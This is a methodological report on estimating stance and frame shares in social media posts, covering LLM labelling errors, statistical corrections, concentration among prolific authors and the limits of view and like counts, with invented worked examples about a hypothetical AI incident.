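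Large language models have made it much easier to detect stance on new targets, because they can work from instructions alone. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) used a prompt that defined stance, named the target and told the model to answer with "a single word: FAVOR or AGAINST", with no neutral option. In the invented sample, a model given such a prompt would have to label each of the 4,000 posts that contain only links, jokes and questions as FAVOR or AGAINST.

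*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with all three labels on 3,006 short English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations. In each conversation, the model had to label the last message. One model, Jev, is specialised and only chooses from a fixed list of options. The table gives the average F1 over the three labels, multiplied by 100.

| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
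|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on labelled examples | 79.9 | 60.9 |

On the English texts, the choice of model made little difference, and a small, older model with training did slightly better than the others. The models differed more on the conversations, where Jev confused "favour" with "against" 373 times and GPT-5.6 only 35 times. GPT-5.6 still mislabelled about 655 messages. In the other 620 or so, it either missed a position or found one where the human coders saw none. These errors directly change the share of posts counted as taking a position.

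All five models that worked from instructions also did worse when the target was a claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6 scored 78.0 on noun phrases and 70.7 on claims. This is a concern for counting frames, because a frame such as "the incident was a publicity stunt" is a claim. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so both models could probably do better with it on. Labelling the English texts with GPT-5.6 cost $3.90, and at that rate the invented sample would cost about $13, so most of the expense in a careful study is now the human labelling.

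### Irony, quotation and missing context

Accuracy differs greatly between easy and hard posts, which an average score doesn't show. Niu and Zhang rated the difficulty of tweets on seven features, including whether the target is named, whether the stance is indirect and whether the tweet replies to or quotes something the reader can't see. GPT-4o-mini was right on 86% of a large group of easy tweets from the SemEval task, but on 37.5% of the hardest group.

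The type of error also changed with difficulty. On easier tweets the model tended to see opposition that wasn't there, and on the hardest it answered "none" three quarters of the time. Niu and Zhang tried 15 remedies on hard tweets, such as asking for more reasoning, looking up background information and having several copies of the model debate. These often replaced one error with the other. Prompts that encouraged the model to look for implied meaning reduced the false "none" labels but led it to find more positions that the posters hadn't taken. The models in the study are old, and a language model rather than people rated the difficulty, but better models are unlikely to remove the main problem, because nobody can reliably label a post that says only "lol, sure" when the post it quotes is missing.

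Keyword searches return many posts of this kind. Li and colleagues gave the models each conversation up to the message they had to label, but a researcher who searched for "Hugging Face" may have only one reply from the middle of an argument.

Irony is hard to detect even with sound and pictures. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested models on two sarcasm collections that combine these with words. The best model without special training scored 63 on one and 65 on the other, compared with 70 and 74 for older methods trained on the task. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a post extravagantly praises Donald Trump's business skills. The model's output noted that the praise might be sarcastic, since successful business leaders don't always make successful politicians, but concluded that the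 author supported Trump.

Common knowledge of that sort helps less with a new incident. In July 2026, even experts disagreed about how far the AI had acted on its own, so a model couldn't use plausibility alone to classify "Sure, it escaped all by itself" as sincere or ironic. If people who suspect a stunt use irony more often than people who are frightened, the classifier will miss more of the suspicious posts, and a larger sample won't correct that bias.

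### Stance towards AI on Weibo

In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label stance. They collected 595,403 posts about generative AI from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, covering January 2023 to September 2024. A trained classifier picked out 203,657 posts that seemed to discuss AI's effects on society. The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then labelled the topics and stance of these posts. This left 151,083 posts on social effects with a valid stance of negative, neutral or positive.

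The researchers checked the model against human labels on 200 posts, more than the 60 to 100 that people checked in Google's Reddit study. The model's stance labels matched the human labels 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.716, which means chance alone would have produced about 30% agreement. With 200 posts, the margin of error on the 80% is about 5.5 percentage points. If one in five labels is wrong across all 151,083 posts, about 30,000 posts have the wrong stance.

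The target of the stance is less clear. The model labelled 83% of posts about misinformation and deepfakes as negative, but a post that denounces a fraudster for using a deepfake could be negative in sentiment and neutral in its stance towards AI.

Lai and colleagues found no systematic change in stance over the 20 months they analysed. The estimated share of negative posts rose by 0.32 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.82 to 2.47. This estimate holds the mix of topics and search terms constant. Without this adjustment, a burst of posts about deepfakes in late August 2024 could have looked like a turn against AI. But the interval reflects only variation between posts, not errors in the labels.

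### How errors change a share

If a researcher knows how often a classifier makes each kind of error, it is possible to work back from the share it reports to the true one. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the posts that allege a stunt. This is its recall, which is also called sensitivity. It correctly leaves 90% of the other posts unflagged, which is its specificity. On a second invented set of 10,000 posts, it flags 14%. The true share is then much lower:

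true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.70 = 5.7%

About 571 of the 10,000 posts allege a stunt. The classifier finds 457 of them and wrongly flags 943 others, so two thirds of its flags are wrong. It would flag 10% of the posts even if none of them alleged a stunt.

This formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen correction and comes from medical testing, where doctors use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Its weakness is that its result depends heavily on the error rates, which researchers also have to estimate. If the 90% specificity came from a check of 200 posts that didn't allege a stunt, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 94%. The true share could then be anywhere from zero to about 11%.

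False alarms matter most when a position is rare, as with the 3% frame in the first section. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when only 0.1% of items break a rule, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will overstate the share of violations by 90%. Measuring such a low false alarm rate requires people to check many items that don't break the rule, so the paper bases the size of its human-checked sample on the number of those items.

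### False trends

Many studies focus more on whether a share rose or fell than on its exact size. Using the same classifier for both periods does not cancel out its errors. Even if its error rates stay constant, the measured change is smaller than the real one. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a rise in the true share from 20% to 30% appears as a rise from 24% to 31%. On Weibo, constant error rates would have made any real shift in stance look smaller than it was.

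Error rates that change over time can create a false trend. Suppose that 20% of posts allege a stunt in both July and August. In July people make the accusation bluntly, and the classifier finds 80% of these posts. By August the accusation has become a running joke, and the classifier finds only 50%. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other posts in both months, the measured share falls from 24% to 18%, and the researcher may report that people are becoming less suspicious when only their style has changed. The same error can make one community look more trusting than another just because its members are more sarcastic.

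Human labels can have the same fault. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026), which used news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, notes that annotation habits differ between teams. If one person labels the July posts and another the August posts, a difference in how they label will look like a change in opinion. Mixing the posts before dividing them between coders prevents this. Researchers also need to check the classifier's error rates separately for each week or community they compare, so fine-grained trend charts require many human labels. A chart of ten weeks with 200 checked posts per week needs 2,000.

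### How the choice of model and prompt can reverse a finding

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance detection, with 18 language models and several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels. One hypothesis was that tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem.

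GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate. Its labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and a difference in the opposite direction 4% of the time. Even some tasks with high accuracy (F1 scores above 0.93) led to wrong conclusions about half the time.

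Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction. A company that wanted to show its critics were losing support could try a few prompts and publish the result that suited it best, and the published method would look normal.

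These numbers exaggerate the problem in one respect. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and machine labels give 0.04, the results are almost the same, but Baumann and colleagues count this as a wrong conclusion because the two values fall on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. Errors were most common near that threshold. The models are also older than those in Li and colleagues' test. But Baumann and colleagues generally removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so their tasks were in some ways easier than a real study.

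They recommend choosing the models and prompts before seeing the results, and reporting every combination tried. For a simple share, this could mean running five reasonable prompts and publishing the range. If the share of stunt posts varies from 20% to 35% between prompts, a single figure of 27.5% is too precise, whatever its margin of error.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

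It is possible to keep the scale of machine labels while using human ones to remove their bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the software's error on a small labelled sample and subtract it from the result for the rest:

corrected share = machine share in the unchecked posts − (machine share − human share in the checked posts)

Suppose the two coders discuss their disagreements over the 500 invented posts and settle on 150 that allege a stunt, or 30%. The classifier from the start of the report misses 20% of stunt posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It finds 120 of the 150 stunt posts and wrongly flags 18 others, so it flags 138 of the 500 checked posts, or 27.6%. It flags 27.5% of the other 9,500 posts. Subtracting the classifier's error in the checked posts gives a corrected share of 27.5 − (27.6 − 30.0) = 29.9%.

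The margin of error is 2.9 points, compared with 4.0 points using the 500 human labels alone. Reaching 2.9 points without the software would take about 1,000 human labels. The method needs no assumption about why the classifier makes mistakes, but the checked posts must be a random sample that the researcher hasn't also used to improve the prompt.

A poor classifier can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone would. In the second invented set, where the true share is 5.7% and the classifier flags 14%, 500 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 2.0 points. The basic correction would widen it to 2.8 points, because it adds the noise from the false alarms. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), deals with this by adjusting how much weight the machine labels get.

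Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a similar method, design-based supervised learning, for studies that go on to relate the labels to something else, such as the author's party. In their simulation with 90% accurate machine labels, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method replaces each label with a corrected value:

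corrected value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of a human check

The second term applies only to posts that people checked. In the simplest version, the predicted label is the machine label, with 1 for a stunt and 0 otherwise. When people check 500 of 10,000 posts, each post has a 0.05 probability of being checked, so each mistake they find counts 20 times. A missed stunt post gets a value of 20 and a wrongly flagged post gets −19. These values make no sense for single posts, but their average over the invented sample is 0.299, the same 29.9% as before. In the full method, another model first uses other information about each post to improve the prediction.

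The probability of a human check can vary between posts. A researcher could check one in ten flagged posts and one in fifty of the others, as long as the probabilities are known and none is zero. Checking only the posts that the model labels with low confidence would break this rule, and mistakes in its high-confidence labels would go unnoticed.

Both methods still need human labels. Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related correction, and both sharply reduced false discoveries. But they missed real differences more often than simply mixing human and machine labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used language models.

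Researchers can calculate beforehand how many labels they need, using the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The paper warns that treating machine labels as if they were human ones leads to samples that are too small. Software for the corrections is also available, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several options, including the R package dsl.

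### When people disagree about the right label

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for many posts. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) used prediction-powered inference to estimate what share of more than 17 million German tweets portrayed an opponent as an enemy rather than merely criticising one. Both researchers labelled the same 1,000 tweets using their own definitions and disagreed on 256 (kappa = 0.57). They settled these cases by discussion. The model they chose reached an average F1 of 0.70 against the final labels, and they estimated that about a third of the tweets portrayed someone as an enemy.

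Human disagreement limits a classifier's measured accuracy. If the two coders of the invented posts make mistakes independently and equally often, their 84% agreement means that each is right about 91% of the time, since 0.91² + 0.09² is about 0.84. A perfect classifier would then match either coder's labels only about 91% of the time. A reported accuracy of 97% against one coder would probably mean that the classifier had learned that coder's habits. Labels that several people agree on after discussion allow a higher score, but they may partly reflect who argued most persuasively.

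High agreement between human coders doesn't show that a task is safe to automate. Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between that agreement and how often machine labels led to wrong conclusions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) accounts for disagreement among fact-checkers in its estimates. Junior fact-checkers labelled many of the posts without review, so the paper uses the reviewed posts to estimate how often review changes a junior's label. It treats these changes as a source of uncertainty in the estimated share of mis/disinformation.

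The effect can be larger than the sampling error. In the invented example, both coders saw a stunt allegation in 110 of the 500 posts, and at least one did in 190. The corrected share would be 21.9% if the rules counted only the 110 clear cases, and 37.9% if they counted all 190. Both figures fall outside the margin of 2.9 points around 29.9%.

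## How far do a few prolific authors decide the result?

Even if every post is labeled correctly, a share of posts gives the most weight to whoever posts the most. Suppose that of the 4,000 authors in the invented sample, 1,920 write one post about the July incident, 2,040 write two, and 40 write 100 each. Those 40 are 1% of the authors and produce 40% of the 10,000 posts. Any one of them could change the stunt frame's share by up to one percentage point.

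### How unevenly people post

Real platforms can be more uneven than this. Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) linked a survey of 2,791 American adults on Twitter to their accounts and found that the most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. The median user in that group tweeted 138 times a month, compared with twice a month for the median user among the rest. Pew's later *Comparing highly active and less active tweeters* studied 917 public accounts over the summer of 2021 and found that the top 25% of users wrote 97% of the tweets. Pew (2024) also found that the top 25% of adult TikTok users posted 98% of the public videos, and that about half of adult users had never posted one.

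These figures include people who never post and so can't appear in a sample of posts. Activity is also very uneven among those who do post. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit comments from 2021 in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*. In a typical month, 20% of commenters wrote 84% of the comments, and about half commented only once. Larger communities were more unequal than small ones, and simulations showed that this wasn't just because a bigger group is more likely to include a few very active people.

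Some kinds of content come from even fewer people. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered US voters during the 2020 election. They found that 2,107 of them (0.3%) accounted for 80% of the group's tweets linking to fake news sites, and that this level of concentration was not typical of Twitter. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of election posts on X, found that 10% of the users who shared AI-generated images contributed 80% of those images.

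Newer figures often measure attention instead of posting. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) found that 1% of users received 61.5% of all engagement (visible reactions such as likes and reposts), and *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) describes growing inequality in followers. Neither result shows how concentrated posting is. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) found that inequality in both posting and reactions stayed fairly stable over time on X, YouTube and Gab. This suggests the older figures are still a rough guide, although the X data end in February 2023.

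Posts about AI look less concentrated. *ChatGPT* (2023) collected more than 330,000 tweets about the chatbot from its first two and a half months, an average of 1.99 per account. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of a Reddit forum. The median user had posted once, and only 32 had posted more than 50 times. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) studied Reddit posts by people who described a romance with an AI companion, and 91% of the 2,817 authors had posted only once.

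Part of the difference comes from how researchers select posts. *Technically Love* started with 1.38 million posts, about 3.5 per user, and filtered them down to 3,292, or 1.2 per author. A narrow filter removes most of what a prolific author writes. Both Reddit studies also left out comments, where regulars are often most active. In a study of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted debates about AI risk for more than a decade, 454 authors wrote 901 posts, about two each, while 1,622 people wrote 12,768 comments, about eight each. Collecting whole threads captures replies that contain no search word, but it will therefore probably also increase the share of the sample that comes from a few prolific authors.

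### Measuring concentration

The average number of posts per author is the easiest measure to calculate, but it doesn't show how concentrated the posts are. It is 2.5 in the invented sample, where the top 1% of authors wrote 40% of the posts. It would also be 2.5 if half the authors had written two posts and half had written three, but the top 1% would then have written only 1.2% of the posts. The share written by the top 1% is more useful, though it doesn't show how the other 99% differ from each other.

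The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, takes every author into account:

Gini = average difference between two authors / (2 × average posts per author)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone posts equally often and approaches 1 if one person writes everything. In the invented sample, authors average 2.5 posts each, and two authors drawn at random differ by 2.44 posts on average, so the coefficient is 2.44 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.49. It was only 0.14 for the posts about AI romance.

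Gini coefficients are comparable only if they are calculated for the same kinds of people. If the researcher added 4,000 silent readers to the invented sample, the coefficient would rise from 0.49 to 0.74 with no new posts. In very uneven data, the coefficient is also so close to 1 that it barely distinguishes one case from another. Pecile and colleagues therefore calculated it from the logarithms of the counts.

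### What 10,000 posts are worth

Concentration matters for the margin of error because people repeat themselves. After reading 99 posts by someone who thinks the incident was a stunt, a researcher learns little from the hundredth. The design effect measures how much this repetition inflates the variance of an estimate, compared with a sample of independent posts:

design effect = 1 + correlation × (posts per author − 1)

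Suppose the correlation between posts by the same author is 0.6. A correlation of 0 would mean that two posts by one author are no more alike than posts by two different authors, and a correlation of 1 would mean that each author takes the same position in every post.

For the number of posts per author, the formula needs an average over posts, not over authors. If the researcher picks a post at random, how many posts did its author write? For 4,000 of the posts the answer is 100, for 4,080 it is two, and for 1,920 it is one:

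(4,000 × 100 + 4,080 × 2 + 1,920 × 1) / 10,000 = 41

The design effect is then 1 + 0.6 × (41 − 1) = 25. The effective sample size is 10,000 / 25 = 400, meaning that the 10,000 posts give the same precision as 400 independent ones. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it is five times as large. It rises from about 1 percentage point to about 5 for a share of 50%, and from 0.9 to 4.5 for the stunt frame's 30%.

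Using the ordinary average of 2.5 posts per author would give a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of about 5,300, which is far too optimistic. In a sample this concentrated, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between posts by the same author gives a design effect of 5 and reduces the effective sample size to 2,000.

The wider margin applies when the researcher treats the authors as a sample of people who might have posted, for example to compare July with August. If the 10,000 posts are everything people wrote about the incident on one platform, 30% is the correct share of those posts.

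Concentration makes a result less stable, but biases it only if prolific authors hold different views from the rest. On Twitter in 2019, Pew Research Center found only modest differences. Among the top 10% of tweeters, 61% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 60% of other users. The two groups differed much more in what they wrote about. In the previous 30 days, 42% of the top tweeters had posted about politics, compared with 13% of other users.

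### What each remedy changes

The effect of each remedy depends on who wrote the stunt posts. Suppose 30 of the 40 prolific authors wrote 2,000 of them, about 67 each, and the other ten wrote none. The remaining 1,000 came from 570 occasional authors who posted nothing else. These numbers imply a correlation of about 0.6. Every margin in the table except the first uses authors rather than posts as the units of the sample.

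| Method | Stunt share | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Count every post as independent | 30% | 0.9 |
| Count every post, but resample whole authors | 30% | 4.4 |
| Keep at most ten posts per author | 18.8% | 1.5 |
| Leave out the 40 most prolific authors | 16.7% | 1.3 |
| Give each author one vote | 15% | 1.1 |

Resampling whole authors leaves the share unchanged and corrects only its margin of error. The researcher draws 4,000 authors at random from the sample, putting each one back after the draw, and includes all of an author's posts each time that author is drawn. Some prolific authors will appear twice in a set of 4,000 and others not at all. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the range, here about 26% to 34%. Dai and colleagues resampled posts rather than authors, which ignores the error that prolific authors introduce. This probably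 made little difference to their main findings, because the 2,253 posts about using ChatGPT for therapy came from 2,052 people.

Capping the number of posts per author is a compromise, and the level of the cap is arbitrary. In the invented sample, a cap of five would give 17.7% and a cap of 20 would give 20.6%. The researcher should keep a random selection of each author's posts, because keeping the first ones would favour the early days of the incident.

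Leaving out the top accounts works best as a test. The fall from 30% to 16.7% shows that the headline figure depends heavily on 1% of the authors, but it doesn't make 16.7% the correct figure. The same test can also support a finding. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Without the top 1% of accounts it was still 0.786, so those accounts could not explain all the inequality. Researchers should decide how many accounts to drop before they see what those accounts posted, so that they can't choose a cutoff that removes views they dislike.

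Giving each author one vote measures the share of people who use the frame, rather than the share of posts that use it. The margin of error is smaller here because 4,000 authors provide more information than an effective sample of 400 posts. With these numbers, the share is 15% whether the researcher counts everyone who ever used the frame or only those who used it in most of their posts. But the researcher can only count accounts, so one person with 50 accounts gets 50 votes.

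### Did opinions move, or did the authors change?

A share can change between two periods even if nobody changes their mind. In a separate invented example, 10% of posts by security specialists allege a stunt, and 40% of posts by everyone else do. In July the specialists write 1,000 posts and the others write 2,000, so 100 + 800 = 900 of the 3,000 posts, or 30%, allege a stunt. By August most of the others have lost interest, and their group writes only 500 posts. The specialists still write 1,000, so the share falls to (100 + 200) / 1,500 = 20%. On a chart, suspicion would appear to fade, although neither group has become less suspicious.

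A change in who posts can also hide a real shift. If the figures in August were 20% for specialists and 50% for the others, both groups would have become more suspicious by 10 points. But the overall share would be (200 + 250) / 1,500 = 30%, the same as in July. If the researcher weights the August figures by the July mix, with two posts by others for every one by a specialist, the overall share is 40%, which shows the 10-point rise. This works only if the researcher can tell which group each author belongs to.

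A more direct method is to follow the same people. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) sampled 3,000 users who had tweeted about generative AI and collected 3.4 million of their tweets, including older ones, to see whether their attitudes to AI had changed. This removes the effect of newcomers, but people who chose to tweet about generative AI may have changed in ways that others did not. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compared each post with other posts by the same author. Authors who used AI most also posted more and wrote about different topics, so a comparison of AI-written posts with all other posts would have partly reflected differences between authors.

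Researchers cannot follow individuals when most of them post only once, so the study of AI romance could analyse trends only across posts. On r/ChatGPT, about half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. Among requests for help, the share asking for guidance or how to use the product fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Dai and colleagues interpret this as users' expectations becoming more settled. That may be true of the community, but the posts from 2023 and 2025 came mostly from different people.

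The LessWrong study tried to use author activity to interpret a trend of this kind. It classified 884 posts about AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. "Abstract" posts were about future dangers, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, and "tangible" posts were about the misuse of existing systems, for example to write malware. The classifier compared each post with example sentences of each kind and agreed with human coders on 85% of 40 test posts. The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT's release. GPT-4's release in March 2023 had a similar but weaker effect, which lost statistical significance when the researchers kept only the posts their classifier was most confident about.

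To find out whether the forum consisted of rival camps, the researchers counted how many authors had written posts of both kinds. The overlap was 94% when they included posts the classifier was unsure about, and 2.3% when they included only the clearest cases. They concluded that most authors took part in a shared discussion and had shifted their attention together.

The 94% overlap is hard to reconcile with the number of posts. With about two posts per author, nearly every author would have had to write exactly two, one about each risk, though perhaps a single ambiguous post could count as both. Overlap is also a weak test of whether individuals changed. Someone who wrote about both risks equally before and after ChatGPT would count towards the overlap without having shifted, and newcomers interested in misuse could have produced the whole rise. A stronger test would compare the earlier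 and later posts of each author who posted in both years, though there may be too few such authors for a precise answer.

### Prolific authors and influence

A reasonable objection to all these remedies is that the people who post most may also shape the debate. Counting each author once gives a security researcher's detailed thread on the July break-in the same weight as a stranger's joke. If the aim is to learn which explanations are likely to spread, discounting frequent posters could remove the most important part of the data.

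The study of fake news gives this objection some support. Of the registered voters on Twitter, 5.2% followed at least one of the 2,107 heavy sharers, and the median heavy sharer ranked in the 86th percentile for network influence. Heavy sharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower from the accounts that person followed. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that at most 7.1% of the heavy sharers were automated accounts, so most were probably real people who reposted a great deal.

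But most prolific users receive little attention. In the 2021 study, a highly active Twitter user typically received 37 likes and one retweet in a month across all their posts, and only 14% of the group's posts were original tweets. On Moltbook, upvotes were much more concentrated than posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.99 compared with 0.60, so many of the agents that posted often must have received little attention. A measure of influence should therefore weight authors by their audience, because a count of posts gives someone who wrote 100 unread posts a hundred times the weight of someone who wrote one widely read post.

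## What can be said without knowing how many people saw a post?

To weight posts by their audience, a researcher needs each post's reach, meaning the number of people who saw it. Platforms rarely publish this. Outsiders can usually get a view count at best, and on some sites only likes, votes or follower numbers.

### What counts as a view

Most posts on X carry a view count that anyone can read. According to X's *About view counts*, the count goes up each time a logged-in user views the post anywhere on the site. Authors' views of their own posts count, and someone who views a post on a computer and then on a phone adds two views. Views on other websites don't count, so a post that newspapers embed in their articles may have many more readers than counted views.

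On 24 August 2026, while people were still discussing the July break-in, YouTube began counting a view from the first frame in every format, even if the video started only because a cursor was resting on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). The older measure, now called "engaged views", requires a click or a few seconds of watching. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that YouTube never published how many seconds. Because the new rule applies only from that date, the October total for a July video mixes the two definitions. A September video would probably show more views than a July one even if people had watched both equally.

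Tubefilter (2025) reported that Instagram counts every start or replay of a short video as a view, and that TikTok had disclosed less about its method. Adding up views from several sites therefore mixes different units. Reddit shows readers other than the poster a score based on upvotes and downvotes, and Bluesky publishes likes, reposts and replies but no views.

X also hides who liked a post from everyone except the liker and the post's author, as *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) explains. Reposters are still public, so an outsider can check whether the same 50 accounts reposted every post alleging that an incident was a stunt, but not whether the same accounts liked them all.

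When view counts are unavailable, social listening firms often report an "estimated reach" based on follower numbers. This is at best a potential audience, since many followers never see a given post and many non-followers do. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) points out that most views on TikTok come from a feed of recommendations, so a video's reach depends only loosely on its author's follower count.

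Even a public view count can be wrong when another site copies it. Digg has two pages about the same X post on the July incident. One shows 194 combined views and the other 35,200, but both show about 690 likes. People normally have to view a post to like it, so a post with 690 likes should have more than 194 views. The lower view count probably belongs to a repost and the likes to the original, though this is an inference from the numbers. A researcher weighting posts by views would give this one less than 1% as much weight using the first page as using the second. Flagging every post with more likes than views is a quick way to catch such errors.

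### Repeat views and the age of a post

Total views can exceed the number of people who saw the posts, and the gap grows when a few authors write much of the sample. Suppose one of the 40 prolific authors in the invented sample has 1,000 followers who see all 100 of that author's posts. The posts collect 100,000 views from 1,000 people. Even with an exact count of the different people who saw each post, the researcher couldn't work out how many people saw at least one, because the overlap between the posts' audiences is unknown.

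Some viewers are automated accounts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 X accounts in which a language model decided what to like and whom to follow. The accounts came across posts more than 200,000 times. Because they were logged in, each encounter would have counted as a view under X's definition unless X detected the accounts and removed them.

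View counts also depend on when the researcher collects them. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly checked the view counts of thousands of random tweets in January 2023. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to get half of the views it would have after 24 hours. The fastest tenth took 7 minutes or less, and the slowest tenth took almost six hours or more. Growth slowed sharply after the first day. Between the first day and the third, almost a third of the tweets that had any views gained none, and only about one in 20 gained more than 50%.

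For an incident, this can bias the comparison between frames. If a researcher collected posts on the evening of 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility, posts blaming OpenAI would be a few hours old at most, while posts about an unknown attacker could have been gathering views for five days. Weighting by views would then make blame for OpenAI look less prominent than it soon became. Researchers can avoid this by recording every post's view count at the same age, such as one week. Collecting all the counts once, a month later, would also work for most posts, but by then some authors will have deleted theirs, and new readers may have discovered a few old posts.

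### Likes and upvotes as a substitute

Without view counts, researchers often weight posts by engagement, which can give a very different result from a plain count. A language model assigned one theme to each of 199 reader comments on a *New York Times* guest essay about the danger of AI, then added up the upvotes for each theme. The table shows four of the themes.

| Theme | Comments | Share of comments | Upvotes | Share of upvotes |
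|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's not an agent": AI wants nothing, and humans configured it | 16 | 8.0% | 200 | 4.6% |
| "We will not stop ourselves": greed will keep the race going | 8 | 4.0% | 547 | 12.5% |
| The alarm is itself marketing | 8 | 4.0% | 152 | 3.5% |
| Private laboratories are reckless | 3 | 1.5% | 263 | 6.0% |

"It's not an agent" has the most comments of any named theme, but "We will not stop ourselves" has almost three times as large a share of upvotes. Comments in the first theme averaged 12.5 upvotes, compared with 68 in the second.

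These upvotes measure approval by readers of one newspaper. They don't show how many people read a comment, because someone who read it and disagreed left no upvote. Early comments also had longer to collect upvotes. The fourth theme has only three comments, so a single popular one could account for most of its 263 upvotes.

The sorting left out comments with fewer than two upvotes, which affects the share of comments much more than the share of upvotes. Suppose there were 200 such comments with one upvote each. The share of all comments arguing that AI is not an agent could then be anywhere from 4% to 54%, depending on how many of the 200 made that argument, but the theme's share of upvotes could only be between 4.4% and 8.7%. The upvote shares are therefore much safer to quote, as long as readers know what upvotes measure.

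Studies with both view and like counts show that likes can be a poor guide to views. *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates* (Miwa and Sasahara, 2026) analysed 44,331 videos related to the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. Videos mentioning Shinji Ishimaru, a former small-city mayor who finished second, had about 990 million views. There were more than twice as many videos mentioning the winner, Yuriko Koike, but they had about 440 million views. Excluding clips re-edited by third parties, however, videos mentioning Ishimaru got about 36% fewer likes and 41% fewer comments than other videos with the same number of views.

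A researcher who had only likes would therefore have underestimated Ishimaru's audience. A fixed correction wouldn't have worked, because the shortfall came mainly from videos posted before the official campaign, and the difference in likes was reversed among videos posted during it. Across the whole sample, likes also rose less than proportionally with views, so weighting by likes underweights the most watched videos.

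The bias can depend on a post's stance, which is worse for measuring frames. Ibrahim and Girmay followed 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 political accounts in April 2026 and found no clear difference in reach between the two sides of any issue. But anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more reactions per view than their opponents. A randomly chosen pro-Palestinian account would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen account from the other side about 82% of the time, and an anti-Trump account would about 75% of the time. A researcher who used likes in place of views would have overestimated the audience for these videos. Posts that blame OpenAI might likewise get more likes per view than posts that calmly explain the breach, because angry readers react more.

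The type of reaction matters too. In the study of hidden likes on X, which covered 1,045 accounts, politicians received 4.5 likes for every repost and technology influencers received about 19. If a politician and a technology influencer each got 1,000 likes for a post about the July incident, we would expect the politician to have about four times as many reposts. Weighting posts by reposts instead of likes would therefore favour the frames politicians preferred.

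*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by Grok, X's own AI model, with human replies in the same conversations. Grok's replies received 8.3% fewer likes but 37.5% fewer replies. The comparison didn't control for views, so part of the gap could be because fewer people saw Grok's replies.

### What ranking algorithms add

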